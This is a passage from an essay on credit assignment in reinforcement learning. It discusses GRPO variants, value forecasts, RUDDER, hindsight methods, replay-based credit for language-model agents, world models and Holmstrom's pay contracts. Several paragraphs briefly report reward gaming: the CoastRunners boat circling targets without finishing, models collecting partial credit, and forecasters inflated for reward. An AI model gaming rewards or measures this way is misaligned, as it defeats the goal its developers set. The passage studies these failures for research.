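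Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The method then applies an attempt's score to every token in it, including false starts in a correct solution and sound steps in a wrong one. All eight attempts are at the same question, so its difficulty doesn't favor any of them in the comparison.

The group average includes the attempt being scored, which violates Williams's condition for a baseline. This is harmless because, with eight attempts, subtracting the average only makes the expected update one eighth smaller and doesn't change its direction.

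Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each question counts. A lone pass among eight attempts scores +2.65, while each pass scores +1 when half the attempts succeed. Rare successes on hard questions therefore affect the model more, as do rare failures on easy ones.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move on one set of attempts. The policy gradient's derivation assumes that the attempts come from the current policy, but after the first update they come from a slightly older one. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's score by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It caps the benefit from changing that ratio, typically once the ratio is about 20% away from 1. After a few updates, the model has to generate new attempts, and generating them took up most of the time in Verma's experiments. Other firms' histories would be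 of little use to such a learner, because those firms followed different policies with unknown probabilities.

### When every attempt gets the same result

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, each result equals the group average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 that teach nothing | Groups of 64 that teach nothing |
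|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |

Verma's first serious attempt at this kind of training ran for 156 steps without any reward, because the task was too hard for the model. In another run, on Countdown puzzles, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer before it was complete, so every attempt scored as a failure. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of the answers were cut off, and the model came close to the maximum reward.

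A model can still be learning when many training steps show zero reward. When Verma trained a model with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, 70% of the steps showed zero reward, and he was ready to stop the run. But the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. He recommends tracking the share of groups whose attempts all got the same score, and counting the all-pass and all-fail groups separately so that the developer can see whether the questions are too easy or too hard.

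Most of the remedies he describes try to produce groups with mixed results:

- The developer starts with questions that the model sometimes gets right and moves to harder ones as it improves. Minsky asked for a graded series of problems for the same reason in 1961.
- Before the pass-or-fail training, the model imitates a few hundred to a few thousand worked examples, so that some of its own attempts succeed.
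- The grader gives partial credit, so that two wrong answers can get different scores. The model may then learn to collect partial credit without getting more answers right.
- The program discards groups in which every attempt got the same score and samples new ones until it has enough mixed groups.

The last remedy comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, which discards groups whose attempts all passed or all failed and samples new ones. This keeps useless groups out of the update, but it gets no extra information from a failure. At a pass rate of 1%, the program needs on average about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 attempts, to find one mixed group. According to Verma, DAPO's developers reported beating an earlier DeepSeek result on the AIME mathematics competition in half as many training steps, while plain GRPO did far worse. DAPO also loosened the limit on how much a token's probability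 can rise in one update, so the comparison doesn't show how much the resampling contributed.

Dr. GRPO, another 2025 variant, corrects a different fault. GRPO averages the update over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000. This weaker penalty on long wrong answers tends to make the model's answers longer. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length.

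### Sample needs compared with evolution strategies

Branwen's figure of 3 to 10 times fewer samples for policy gradients matches what Salimans and colleagues report, but they compared evolution strategies with more refined methods than plain REINFORCE. On most Atari games, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C, a policy gradient method that also learns to predict its results. On simulated robots, they needed up to 10 times as much as TRPO, another refined policy gradient method. Some of the saving that Branwen attributes to backpropagation may therefore come from these refinements.

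The difference in computing was smaller than the difference in data, because evolution strategies skip backpropagation and don't learn forecasts, which reduced the computing needed by a factor of about three. With roughly equal computing, they did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

Evolution strategies should have an advantage on longer runs, because they make their random changes before the run begins and add no noise at each step. The number of parameters matters instead of the length of the run, although Salimans and colleagues point out that extra parameters don't necessarily make a task harder. For example, giving a simple model every input twice doubles its parameters but leaves the problem unchanged.

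"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" presents evolution strategies as a good choice when runs are long, decisions have lasting effects, and no good forecast of the result is available. All three conditions hold for Branwen's firm, but the method requires testing many slightly altered copies, and nobody can copy a firm that way.

### What has to happen more than once

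The policy gradient is an average over many runs of one policy in an unchanging environment. Williams assumed that the environment produces situations and rewards with fixed probabilities, because otherwise the expected reward would change over time.

Crediting a reward to everything that came before it works because the errors cancel out, which happens only if the learner gets into the same situation repeatedly. Demski argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that this is a serious restriction. Researchers usually ensure repetition by dividing a task into separate episodes, such as games. Without episodes, the learner has to rely on the world returning to the same states by itself, and Demski thinks that would take the real world longer than the life of the universe.

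A reader objected that REINFORCE was a counterexample to Demski's broader claim that learning to act requires a separate process of learning to predict. Demski replied that REINFORCE works without predictions only because it groups all of an episode's rewards with all of its actions. The reader then suggested a version without episodes, in which each reward credits all earlier actions, with less credit for older ones. Demski at first called this a fixed and rather bad model of which actions cause which rewards. He then conceded that an action wrongly punished once should be wrongly rewarded another time, so the errors average out. He accepted REINFORCE as a plausible counterexample, though he suspected it still required situations to recur.

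The point about repetition still holds despite his concession, because errors can average out only over many occasions. But the situations don't have to be identical. A Pong player rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, and it learns because its network responds in similar ways to similar screens.

A firm has only one run. Suppose it makes a billion decisions and, as in the example above, only the first affects its survival. The signal is still 0.15, but the noise from the other decisions is about 7,900, more than 50,000 times as large. The update is right on average over all the runs the firm might have had, but that doesn't help the owners of a single firm. An investor with 1,000 such firms could reduce the noise to 250 by averaging their updates. It would take 2.8 billion firms to reduce it to the size of the signal.

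The firm can learn more from a single outcome if it makes the same kind of decision many times. Suppose a shop tosses a coin to decide whether to give credit to each of 101 customers, giving credit is always the right choice, and the shop survives if it gives credit to more than half of them. One parameter controls the probability of giving credit. If the shop survives, it gave credit more often than it refused, so the method makes giving credit more likely. If it fails, it refused more often, so the method makes refusing less likely. Either way, a single run moves the parameter in the right direction. If luck also affected survival, the update would sometimes be wrong, but the founder would still learn something useful about giving credit in a second shop, though almost nothing about the lease, which the first shop signed only once.

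## Tracing credit to single decisions with forecasts, replays and models

Policy gradients credit every decision with the final result, an approach that *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* calls "still crazy, but it works". Branwen's third premise is that a firm cannot do better, because nobody knows who decided what or can observe what would have happened otherwise. But a learner that can estimate the alternative doesn't have to observe it.

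### Forecasts, value and advantage

Suppose an analyst estimates a firm's chance of survival after every important event.

| Event | Forecast afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The firm opens | 0.60 | |
| It hires an accountant | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| It signs a lease | 0.45 | −0.17 |
| A recession begins | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| It goes bankrupt | 0 | −0.20 |

The changes add up to −0.60, which is the outcome (0) minus the first forecast (0.60). The middle forecasts don't affect this total, because each is added once and subtracted once. The changes therefore always account for the whole result, but they credit the right events only if the forecasts are good.

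The *value* of a situation s, written V(s), is the probability that the run will eventually succeed if the learner keeps following its current policy. Q(s, a) is the same probability once the learner has made decision a. The *advantage* of a decision is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better the decision is than the policy's average choice in that situation. If s′ is the situation that follows, the change in the forecast has two parts:

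V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The first bracket is the advantage and the second is luck. Suppose the firm was equally likely to lease premises in the city centre, which leaves it with a 50% chance of survival on average, or in the suburbs, which leaves it with 74%. The average of the two is the 0.62 in the table. The firm chose the centre, so the decision lowered its chance of survival by 12 points. The other 5 points were bad luck, such as roadworks that closed the street a week later. The recession's 25 points were all luck, because the firm didn't decide anything at that step.

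In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski observes that a learner that could see the true expected value would already have its credit assignment done. In the previous section's coin-tossing example, only the first of T decisions mattered, and a yes gave an 80% chance of success while a no gave 20%. With exact forecasts, the first decision has an advantage of +0.3 or −0.3, and its parameter moves by 0.15 in the right direction in every run. The other decisions have an advantage of zero, so they add none of the noise that would otherwise take many runs to average out.

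A decision that the policy always makes has an advantage of zero, however important it is, because the policy's average choice is that same decision. The forecast also assumes that the learner will carry on as before, so opening a foreign branch may have a negative advantage for a firm that doesn't know how to run one, even if a more capable firm would profit from it.

Forecasts learned from outcomes alone contain no information that the outcomes lacked, but they help by combining the results of many runs that passed through similar situations. Confounding can still distort them if the learner's description of a situation omits something that influenced the decision, such as a firm's funding.

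### Learning a forecast from the next forecast

The simplest way to train a forecaster is to wait until a run ends and move all the forecasts it made during the run towards the result. This is called Monte Carlo estimation. It is right on average but noisy, because a firm with a 20% chance of survival may still survive.

Temporal-difference learning instead moves each forecast towards the one that follows it:

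V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α × [V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

where α is the learning rate. At the last step, the actual outcome takes the place of the next forecast. Samuel's checkers program did something similar in the 1950s, when it adjusted its score for a position to agree with the score it obtained by looking a few moves ahead. Richard Sutton gave the method its name and a general theory in 1988.

Suppose an unusual decision leaves a firm with no cash and three months' unpaid rent. The forecaster was trained on 1,000 earlier firms in that situation, of which 200 survived. This firm also survives. Monte Carlo estimation raises the forecast for the unusual decision towards 1. Temporal-difference learning moves it towards 0.2, because it uses the earlier firms' survival rate rather than this firm's outcome.

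This method reduces noise but introduces bias. If this firm had spent its cash on a valuable patent, but the description of its situation didn't mention patents, 0.2 would be the wrong target and more runs wouldn't correct it. Early in training, each forecast also learns from a later one that is little better than a guess.

Early forecasts also take many runs to reflect the outcome. Suppose every run succeeds after passing through the same steps, all forecasts start at zero and α is 0.1. The first run raises only the last forecast, to 0.1. The second run raises the one before it to 0.01. A forecast ten steps from the end takes about 100 runs to reach half its correct value, and one 1,000 steps from the end takes about 10,000.

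Many programs compromise between the two methods. If δₜ is the change in the forecast at step t, they estimate the advantage as

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the accountant in the table gets +0.02. With λ = 1, the later changes count in full and the accountant gets −0.60, the outcome minus the forecast before the hire. With λ = 0.5, the figure is −0.15. A higher λ depends less on the accuracy of the forecasts but blames the accountant for more of the lease and the recession.

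### Paying out the forecast changes

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to avoid passing credit slowly backward from the final result. The method trains a network with memory to read a run from the beginning and predict its final result at every step. The network learns from completed runs, so the actual result is the target for every prediction. The program then replaces the single final reward with a reward at each step, equal to the change in the prediction. For the bankrupt firm, these rewards would be 0.60 at the start, then +0.02, −0.17, −0.25 and −0.20, which sum to zero.

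If the last prediction doesn't match the result, an extra reward at the end makes up the difference. Every run therefore has the same total reward as before, so the best policy doesn't change. If the predictions are exact, the rewards still to come always average zero, so the learner can judge a decision by the reward that immediately follows it.

RUDDER also stores runs whose results the network predicted poorly and trains on them more often, so that rare successes aren't lost among the failures. Arjona-Medina and colleagues tried two other ways of dividing up a prediction that use later parts of a run to judge earlier ones, but these tended to make the redistributed rewards noisier. They report that RUDDER was exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, and that it improved PPO's scores on Atari games, especially those with long delays,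 such as Bowling and Venture. They guarantee only that redistributing the rewards doesn't change which policy is best. A network that predicts badly will still reward the wrong decisions, and the learner may take a long time to recover.

Most later methods still redistribute the reward but divide it differently. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), for example, credits only a few marked steps.

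### Asking the question backwards

Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues reversed the question in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019). A forecast estimates how likely success is after a decision. Their method estimates how likely the decision was, given what happened later. For a pass-or-fail outcome, Bayes' rule connects the two:

Q(s, a) = V(s) × h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

where π is the probability that the policy makes decision a, and h is the probability that it made that decision given that the run succeeded. In the earlier accountant example, half of all firms hired the good accountant and half of all firms survived, but 60% of the survivors had the good accountant. The ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so a firm with the good accountant has a survival chance of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

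If a decision has no effect, it is equally common among successes and failures. The ratio is then 1, and the decision gets no credit or blame. A single run can also improve the estimates for options the learner didn't take, whereas ordinary methods learn about an option only from runs that include it.

However, this formula adds no new evidence. Counting accountants among the survivors uses the same records as comparing the survival rates of firms with different accountants, and funding can confound both. The method is more efficient only if a network can learn h from limited data and apply it to new situations. NeurIPS reviewers praised the idea in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) as novel and potentially significant, but noted its limited empirical support. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still listed learning these probabilities efficiently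 as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) is largely about the difficulty of estimating the ratio. If the policy makes a decision once in 1,000 runs, an error of one percentage point in h changes the ratio by 10.

The original method also has a subtler fault, because it works backwards from the situation in which the reward arrived. Suppose the surviving firm's final accounts bear the accountant's signature. The signature identifies the accountant with certainty, so h is 1 even if the accountant made no difference, and the accountant gets credit for the whole result. COCOA, a method from 2023, instead works backwards from a description of the rewarding event, such as "the firm survived". According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, this reduces the false credit.

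Hindsight can also help a learner discount luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a baseline that uses information about later events. If an observer knows that a recession came, and that firms like this one survive recessions 35% of the time, a bankruptcy is 35 points worse than expected instead of 60. This correction is valid only if the decision didn't influence the later event. If the observer also corrected for the empty shop, and the shop was empty because of its location, the lease would get too little blame for the failure it caused.

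### Replays

A learner that can return to an earlier point in a run can directly measure how well different decisions work there. It restarts from that point many times, tries different decisions, and compares how often each leads to success. Everything before the restart is identical, so earlier decisions and luck can't affect the comparison.

Returning to an earlier point is easy with a language model, because the model's situation is the text so far. To return to the fifth line of a solution, a program gives the model the first five lines and lets it continue. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test the forecasts that PPO's second network learns. It left the rest of PPO unchanged, but estimated the value at each step of a solution by having the model continue from there nine times and taking the share of continuations that reached the right answer.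 A step's advantage was the value after it minus the value before it. The model didn't train on the continuations.

To check both kinds of estimate, they measured the true value of many steps with 256 continuations each. PPO's network came within 5 percentage points of the true value at most 65% of the time, while the estimates from nine continuations did so 70% to 90% of the time. In a harder test, they sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the estimates identified the best one. PPO's network did little better than chance for most of its training.

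This network explained 70% to 90% of the variation in results, so it was well trained by the usual measure. The two findings are compatible because much of the variation can come from differences in problem difficulty. A network that predicts lower success on hard problems can explain most of the variation and still be unable to rank two next steps whose success rates differ by five percentage points, and credit assignment depends on those small differences.

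Nine continuations also give only a crude estimate, because the result must be a multiple of one ninth. If the true value is exactly 50%, the estimate is always off by more than 5 points. The high accuracy of these estimates implies that most steps had values near 0 or 1, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect takes 392 replays of each option, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two options. VinePPO can use far fewer because its errors are unbiased and average out over many problems.

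Replays made each round of VinePPO's training take up to twice as long for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy on competition mathematics in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and a third of the time with the smaller one, even though PPO used settings tuned specifically for it. VinePPO also beat GRPO.

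Replays don't reveal every kind of interaction. In the earlier parity example, where survival depends on whether the number of "yes" decisions is even, half of the continuations succeed whichever way the fifth decision goes, because the later decisions are still random. Only the last decision shows an effect. To detect the fifth decision's effect, the learner must replay the run with all the later decisions held fixed.

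*TrajEvolve* (2026) uses replays of this second kind. It takes a successful run, removes one step, and repeats the remaining actions exactly. If the task now fails, the step was necessary. In one run, a program had to put a clean knife on a side table in a simulated house, and it spent its first four actions searching two unrelated drawers. The replay showed that those actions contributed nothing. This test doesn't work on a failed run, because it isn't informative if the run fails again without the step. TrajEvolve instead uses the labels from successful runs to train a network to find the first mistake in failed ones.

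### Crediting single turns of language-model agents

In each turn, an agent based on a language model writes a message or a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. *TRACE* (2026) points out that the agent's final success or failure doesn't show which turns made success more likely. For example, a programming agent may make progress by finding the right file in one turn, then break the program with a later edit.

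*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested replays on agents that fix faults in real software. After each attempt, the method picks up to four turns at which the model was uncertain, favoring turns that changed files. It restores the software to its state before each of these turns, has the model take a different action, and lets it finish. The original action's score is the original result minus the new one, which is +1 if only the original attempt passed, −1 if only the alternative passed, and 0 if the results were the same. All other turns get the usual GRPO score.

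They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,472 tasks. With replays, it solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software faults, compared with 36.4% after ordinary GRPO with the same number of attempts. Replays used 70% more processor time, but training GRPO for as long as the replay method raised its score only to 36.7%. OpenAI said in February 2026 that this benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because some of its tests reject correct solutions. However, the replay method also gained nearly 5 points on each of two other sets of problems.

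A program that tries alternatives could also improve by finding better solutions to learn from. To check this, Li and colleagues tested another version that used the same replays to replace attempts with better ones, when it found them, instead of assigning credit. With a smaller budget, ordinary GRPO reached 33.3%, replacement 34.4%, and credit assignment 36.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the replays to assign credit.

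Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, compared restarting a failed solution at a random step with restarting at the step the model identified as its first mistake. According to their theory, if a better decision is possible in only one situation in ten, restarting only in those situations reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 100.

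With eight attempts per problem for each method, random restarts did about as well as GRPO. Restarts at the suspected mistake gave the best results on 7 of 10 tests for one model and 6 of 10 for another. On programming problems, the model learned two to three times faster, although its reward was the share of tests its code passed, which gives more information than a single pass or fail. However, on the Olympiad mathematics that supplied the training problems, one of the models scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% after, and some of the largest gains on other subjects varied widely between repeated runs.

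The models were also only moderately good at finding their own mistakes. About half of the restarts came after the error, as judged by a stronger model. Four new attempts found a correct solution 28.7% of the time when the beginning was error-free, compared with 16.3% when it still contained the error.

Replays can also show which member of a team was responsible. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method that goes back to one agent's message, replaces it with another, and lets the rest of the team finish. This gives an unbiased estimate of the message's effect if the record contains everything that affects what follows. In the bankrupt firm, this would mean replacing the sales department's forecast and seeing whether the property team still chose the bad lease.

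Other methods avoid replays by comparing turns from runs that happened to reach the same situation. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) also compares turns from similar situations, because many situations occur only once. *VETTA* (2026) uses learned forecasts, one for each turn and another for each token. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the language model itself, rather than a separately trained network, to estimate how likely each action was given the outcome, so it relies on the model's judgement of what a successful run looks like.

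Researchers have tested most of these methods only on models with up to about 14 billion parameters. Verma writes that a single outcome reward spread over the whole run is still "the workhorse" in practice, and that assigning credit to individual turns is an open problem.

### What replays cost

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of computation. Nine continuations from each of 20 steps take as much work as 90 complete runs, because the average continuation covers half the run. For 1,000 steps, the work equals 4,500 complete runs. This is why Li and colleagues chose only four turns. Replaying each of the four once gained 5.3 points, compared with 5.6 for replaying up to 16.

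The replay method's advantage also depends on the overhead of restoring a situation and replaying from it. In a smaller experiment with one training run per setting, the method scored 36.2% and GRPO scored 33.4%. The method's score fell to 34.8% when Li and colleagues doubled this overhead, and to 33.2%, slightly below GRPO, when they quadrupled it. They also had to exclude tasks that gave different results when repeated, because a difference between two runs of such a task might not come from the action.

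Many situations can't be restored. A program can reset a folder of files, but it can't unsend an email or make a customer forget a bad offer. A firm can't go back to before it signed the lease, so Branwen's premise about firms is correct for replays.

### Learned models of the environment

A learner that can't return to an earlier situation may be able to simulate it with a model of the environment, which predicts the situation that will follow a given decision. For Go and chess, the rules are a perfect model. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned these games by playing against itself. Because it had the rules, it could explore thousands of continuations before each move and train its policy to imitate what the search found, even though the only reward was the result of the game.

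Most environments don't come with rules, so the learner has to learn the model. Branwen's example is PILCO, a method for controlling machines that Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced in 2011. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the movements it has observed, simulates its policy in the model, and calculates how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would change the predicted score. If one more unit of push moves a pole 2 degrees towards upright, and each degree adds 0.03 to the score, that unit adds 0.06. PILCO links such calculations together to trace the score back to the parameters.

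Branwen writes that PILCO can solve Cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, in "as little as 10 episodes", while policy gradients can struggle to solve it in 10,000. This compares a best case for one method with a bad case for the other, so it doesn't establish a typical ratio of 1,000 to 1. The two methods also learn from different amounts of information. PILCO observes the cart and the pole throughout each attempt and has a formula for scoring every position. If an attempt lasts 25 steps and the program records four numbers per step, ten attempts provide 1,000 measurements, whereas ten pass-or-fail outcomes provide at most 10 bits. The comparison is good evidence that observations are valuable, but it provides little evidence about how to learn from a single pass-or-fail outcome.

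Models are so efficient because the learner can check each prediction against what it observes at the next step, even in a run that fails. It can therefore learn a great deal about how its environment works before it first succeeds.

Branwen adds that PILCO needs too much computation for tasks much harder than Cartpole. Researchers have since replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks, which can handle far more complicated environments. Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that DreamerV3, which trains its policy largely inside a learned model, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. It received a reward for each of several milestones on the way, so it also had more than one bit to learn from.

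Simulation errors are the main difficulty. If each simulated step has a 1% chance of going seriously wrong, only 37% of simulations are still sound after 100 steps. Tracing a score backwards through a long simulation is also unstable. If each step multiplies a decision's influence by 0.9, less than 1/30,000 of it remains after 100 steps, and if each step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows to nearly 14,000 times its original size. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give this instability as a reason for comparing predictions instead.

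A model can also predict well on average but miss the effect of a decision. If a robot's camera mostly shows a static room, a model that ignores the robot's arm will still predict nearly all of the picture correctly. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) addresses this by simulating several sequences of actions from the same point during training and pushing the model to keep their consequences distinct.

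### The gradient gap

Forecasts and learned models both require the learner to predict something before it can assign credit. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski suspects that this is unavoidable. He argues that observations show how to correct a prediction. If someone forecasts rain and the day is dry, the dry day shows which way to change the forecast. A decision gets no such correction, because the learner sees only the result of what it did and not the results of the alternatives. He calls this difference the gradient gap, and suggests that a learner improves its policy by first learning to predict the value of situations and then using those predictions to adjust how it acts.

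On this view, "model-free" is a misleading name, because a program that learns only a value forecast has no model of its surroundings but still makes predictions. Demski also considers it cheating to call a method model-free if it can run a simulator without limit, because the simulator is a perfect model that somebody else supplied. VinePPO's replays, which need no forecasting network, depend on such a simulator.

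Demski finds the two-part arrangement unsatisfying as well as inconvenient. The predictor has to optimize only for accuracy, because if it also optimized for reward, it could corrupt the credit it was supposed to assign. If a firm paid managers according to how much the forecast rose after each of their decisions, and also let them write the forecasts, they would soon inflate the forecasts to raise their pay. But a learner has limited time and should concentrate on predicting what matters for its decisions, so it can't keep the two parts fully separate.

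Demski acknowledges that evolution is a counterexample. It improves behaviour directly, without predicting anything, because differences in reproduction provide the correction. He replies that an animal can't use this method during its own life, since the correction is dying or leaving fewer offspring. An artificial version needs someone to decide which variants to keep. That reply is weaker when the outcome bit is already given, because evolution strategies can use the bit as the score without any forecast.

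REINFORCE is the other counterexample, and Demski conceded that it was a plausible one. GRPO strengthens the case, because it trains large language models without forecasting the value of any intermediate step. PPO also improved its models even though its forecasting network could barely tell a good next step from a bad one. Learning to act therefore doesn't strictly require learning to predict values. One could still defend Demski on the grounds that these models had already learned to predict text before they received any reward, although they had learned to predict words rather than success.

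## Feedback from before the final outcome

A real firm counts its sales, costs and faulty products every week, so it can tell how it is doing without waiting to see whether it goes bankrupt. Each of these counts is an *intermediate measure*, a signal available before the final outcome. A learner with access to such signals can rely less on the single pass-or-fail outcome.

Herbert Simon's example of a defective safe, which Denrell and colleagues repeat, shows how much feedback from before the final outcome can shorten a search. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. A thief who learns only whether the door opens has almost no chance of finding the right one. But if each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, which takes on average about 50 tries per dial, or 500 altogether.

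A firm's measures are noisier than clicks but can still save a lot of time. Suppose training the staff on a production line cuts the share of faulty products from 5% to 4% and raises the firm's chance of survival by one percentage point. Detecting the effect on survival would require 78,400 firms, by the earlier sample-size formula. Detecting the effect on faults would require about 13,500 products, half of them from trained staff, and a single factory may make that many in a week.

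The owners can't tell from the number of faults whether the training was worth its cost. They also have to know already that fewer faults are better, just as Samuel had to know that having more pieces is good when he wrote his checkers program.

### Paying managers for more than results

Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that there may be no better way to pay chief executives than by results. It says that excuses and explanations stop mattering at that level, and that attempts to improve on paying by results lead to "Nobel Prize-winning complications". Holmstrom (1979), who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, asked in *Moral hazard and observability* when an owner should base a manager's pay on anything besides the payoff.

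In his model, the owner can't see the manager's effort, a. The owner sees only the payoff, x, which depends on effort and luck. The manager dislikes both effort and risk. A fixed salary protects the manager from bad luck but gives no reason to work, while pay that follows the payoff gives a reason to work but makes the manager carry the luck too. The best contract is a compromise. It departs from pure risk sharing according to the ratio

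fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a)

where f(x, a) is the probability density of payoff x when effort is a, and fₐ is the rate at which that density changes with effort. The ratio is positive for payoffs that extra effort makes more likely, so the manager earns a bonus for those, and it is negative for payoffs that extra effort makes less likely.

Now suppose that both of them can also see a signal, y. Holmstrom proved that a contract using the signal can make both of them better off unless the joint density splits into two factors:

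f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

A signal has value, however noisy it is, unless someone who already knows the payoff can learn nothing more about effort from it. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

A signal can be informative even if the manager has no influence over it. If a flood destroys a crop, the owner can't tell from the harvest how hard the farm workers tried, so their pay shouldn't depend on the harvest beyond ordinary risk sharing. Knowing about the flood therefore helps the owner interpret a bad harvest.

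Holmstrom's main example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine lasts on average. In one numerical version, if the owner could see the effort, the best contract would pay a fixed 0.25 and the machine would last one unit of time on average. If the owner can see only how long the machine lasts, the best contract pays (0.25 + 0.5x)² for a lifetime of x, and the average lifetime falls by half.

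The machine may also fail because of a part that the repairman doesn't look after. If the owner can find out which part broke, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same lifetime when the fault wasn't in one of his parts. His pay still rises with the lifetime in that case, because the longer the machine ran before something else broke, the stronger the evidence that his own parts were sound. An inquiry into the cause of a bankruptcy could serve the same purpose.

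The principle doesn't settle the argument against Branwen. Holmstrom assumed that the signal costs nothing to collect or to write into a contract, and he said that its value may occasionally be negligible. The signal may also be useless if the parties are limited to simple contracts, such as a fixed percentage of profit. The principle seems to imply that companies should adjust pay for their rivals' performance, but they generally don't. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) therefore considers how much additional information is worth, and looks for the settings in which it is worth least.

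Holmstrom's manager also chooses only how hard to work, whereas a chief executive chooses what to work on. Paying for one measurable task can then draw effort away from the others, a problem Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. If schools pay teachers by test scores, for example, teachers may neglect whatever the tests leave out. In such cases, an owner may do best to give a signal little weight even though it is informative.

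However, Branwen's own proposal relies on an intermediate measure. He would tie pay to the share price, which is investors' forecast of future profits. The price changes every trading day and reacts to sales figures and recessions long before a company fails, so an executive paid in shares receives far more feedback than the owner of the imaginary business.

### Learning a long sequence of actions

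In some tasks, an organisation gets no outside indication of whether it is getting closer to its goal. Denrell and colleagues modelled how members of such an organisation can develop their own sense of progress. Their simulated organisation has ten yes-or-no policies, and only one of the 1,024 possible combinations earns a reward. In each period, the person responsible for the current combination changes one policy or none. The search continues until the organisation reaches the rewarded combination. The organisation then starts again from a random combination, and it does this 100 times.

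The members keep their beliefs between searches and update them by temporal-difference learning. A move therefore also gets credit if it leads to a combination from which someone already knows how to reach a successful outcome. Denrell and colleagues compared this with crediting only the final move.

At first everyone moved at random, and a search took more than 1,000 periods on average. By the hundredth search, organisations that passed credit back to earlier moves needed about 22 periods, compared with 192 for those that credited only the final move. A random starting point is on average five changes away from the solution, so 22 periods is still more than four times the minimum. The members had learned only part of the route, and they still wandered until they reached a combination that one of them recognised.

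When Denrell and colleagues passed credit back to the last 30 moves instead of just one step, search times fell faster at first but levelled off at a longer time. Most of those 30 moves came from a random walk, and the organisation turned them into a routine. The researchers call this superstitious learning.

Replacing experienced members with new ones who had no beliefs did the most damage near the solution, where every successful search has to pass. Denrell and colleagues compare this with product development. They expect a firm that understands its customers, and so can judge a nearly finished product, to do much better than one that knows only which technical approaches are promising.

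These beliefs come from outcomes alone, like the value forecasts in the previous section. The model also lets every search continue until it succeeds, whereas a firm that searched for 1,000 periods without success would run out of money. Denrell and colleagues acknowledge that their environment never changes and contains no early rewards that could mislead the organisation.

### When the measure replaces the goal

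Early rewards can easily encourage behavior that doesn't help the final outcome. Suppose a gym starts paying its sales staff for each new member but deducts nothing when a member leaves. The staff can then earn more by persuading the same people to leave and rejoin than by finding new ones, so the count of new members stops being a good measure.

Computer programs, too, can earn intermediate rewards without achieving the final goal. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

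Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safer form of extra reward in 1999. The programmer chooses a score Φ for every situation, and each step earns the change in that score:

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

As with RUDDER's redistributed rewards, the intermediate scores cancel out. If Φ is zero at the end of every run, the total of the added rewards depends only on where the run began, so the best policy stays the same. A boat circling the lagoon loses as much added reward on one side as it gains on the other. A badly chosen Φ can still slow learning.

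A company can rarely write its bonuses in this form. According to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, companies instead combine several measures so that staff can't easily game them all, give employees shares, and look for people who want to do useful work anyway.

### A fast learner inside a slow test

Branwen's main answer is the two-level learning described in the first section, in which intermediate measures guide the fast learner. If that learner starts scoring points in ways that don't help it win, a learner guided by measures more closely tied to winning eventually replaces it.

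DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in Quake, where two teams compete to take each other's flags and bring them home. Each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from rewards for events during the game, such as picking up a flag. The reward for each event varied between agents. After sets of matches, the program replaced the agents that won least with copies of better ones, and slightly changed the copies' reward values and learning settings.

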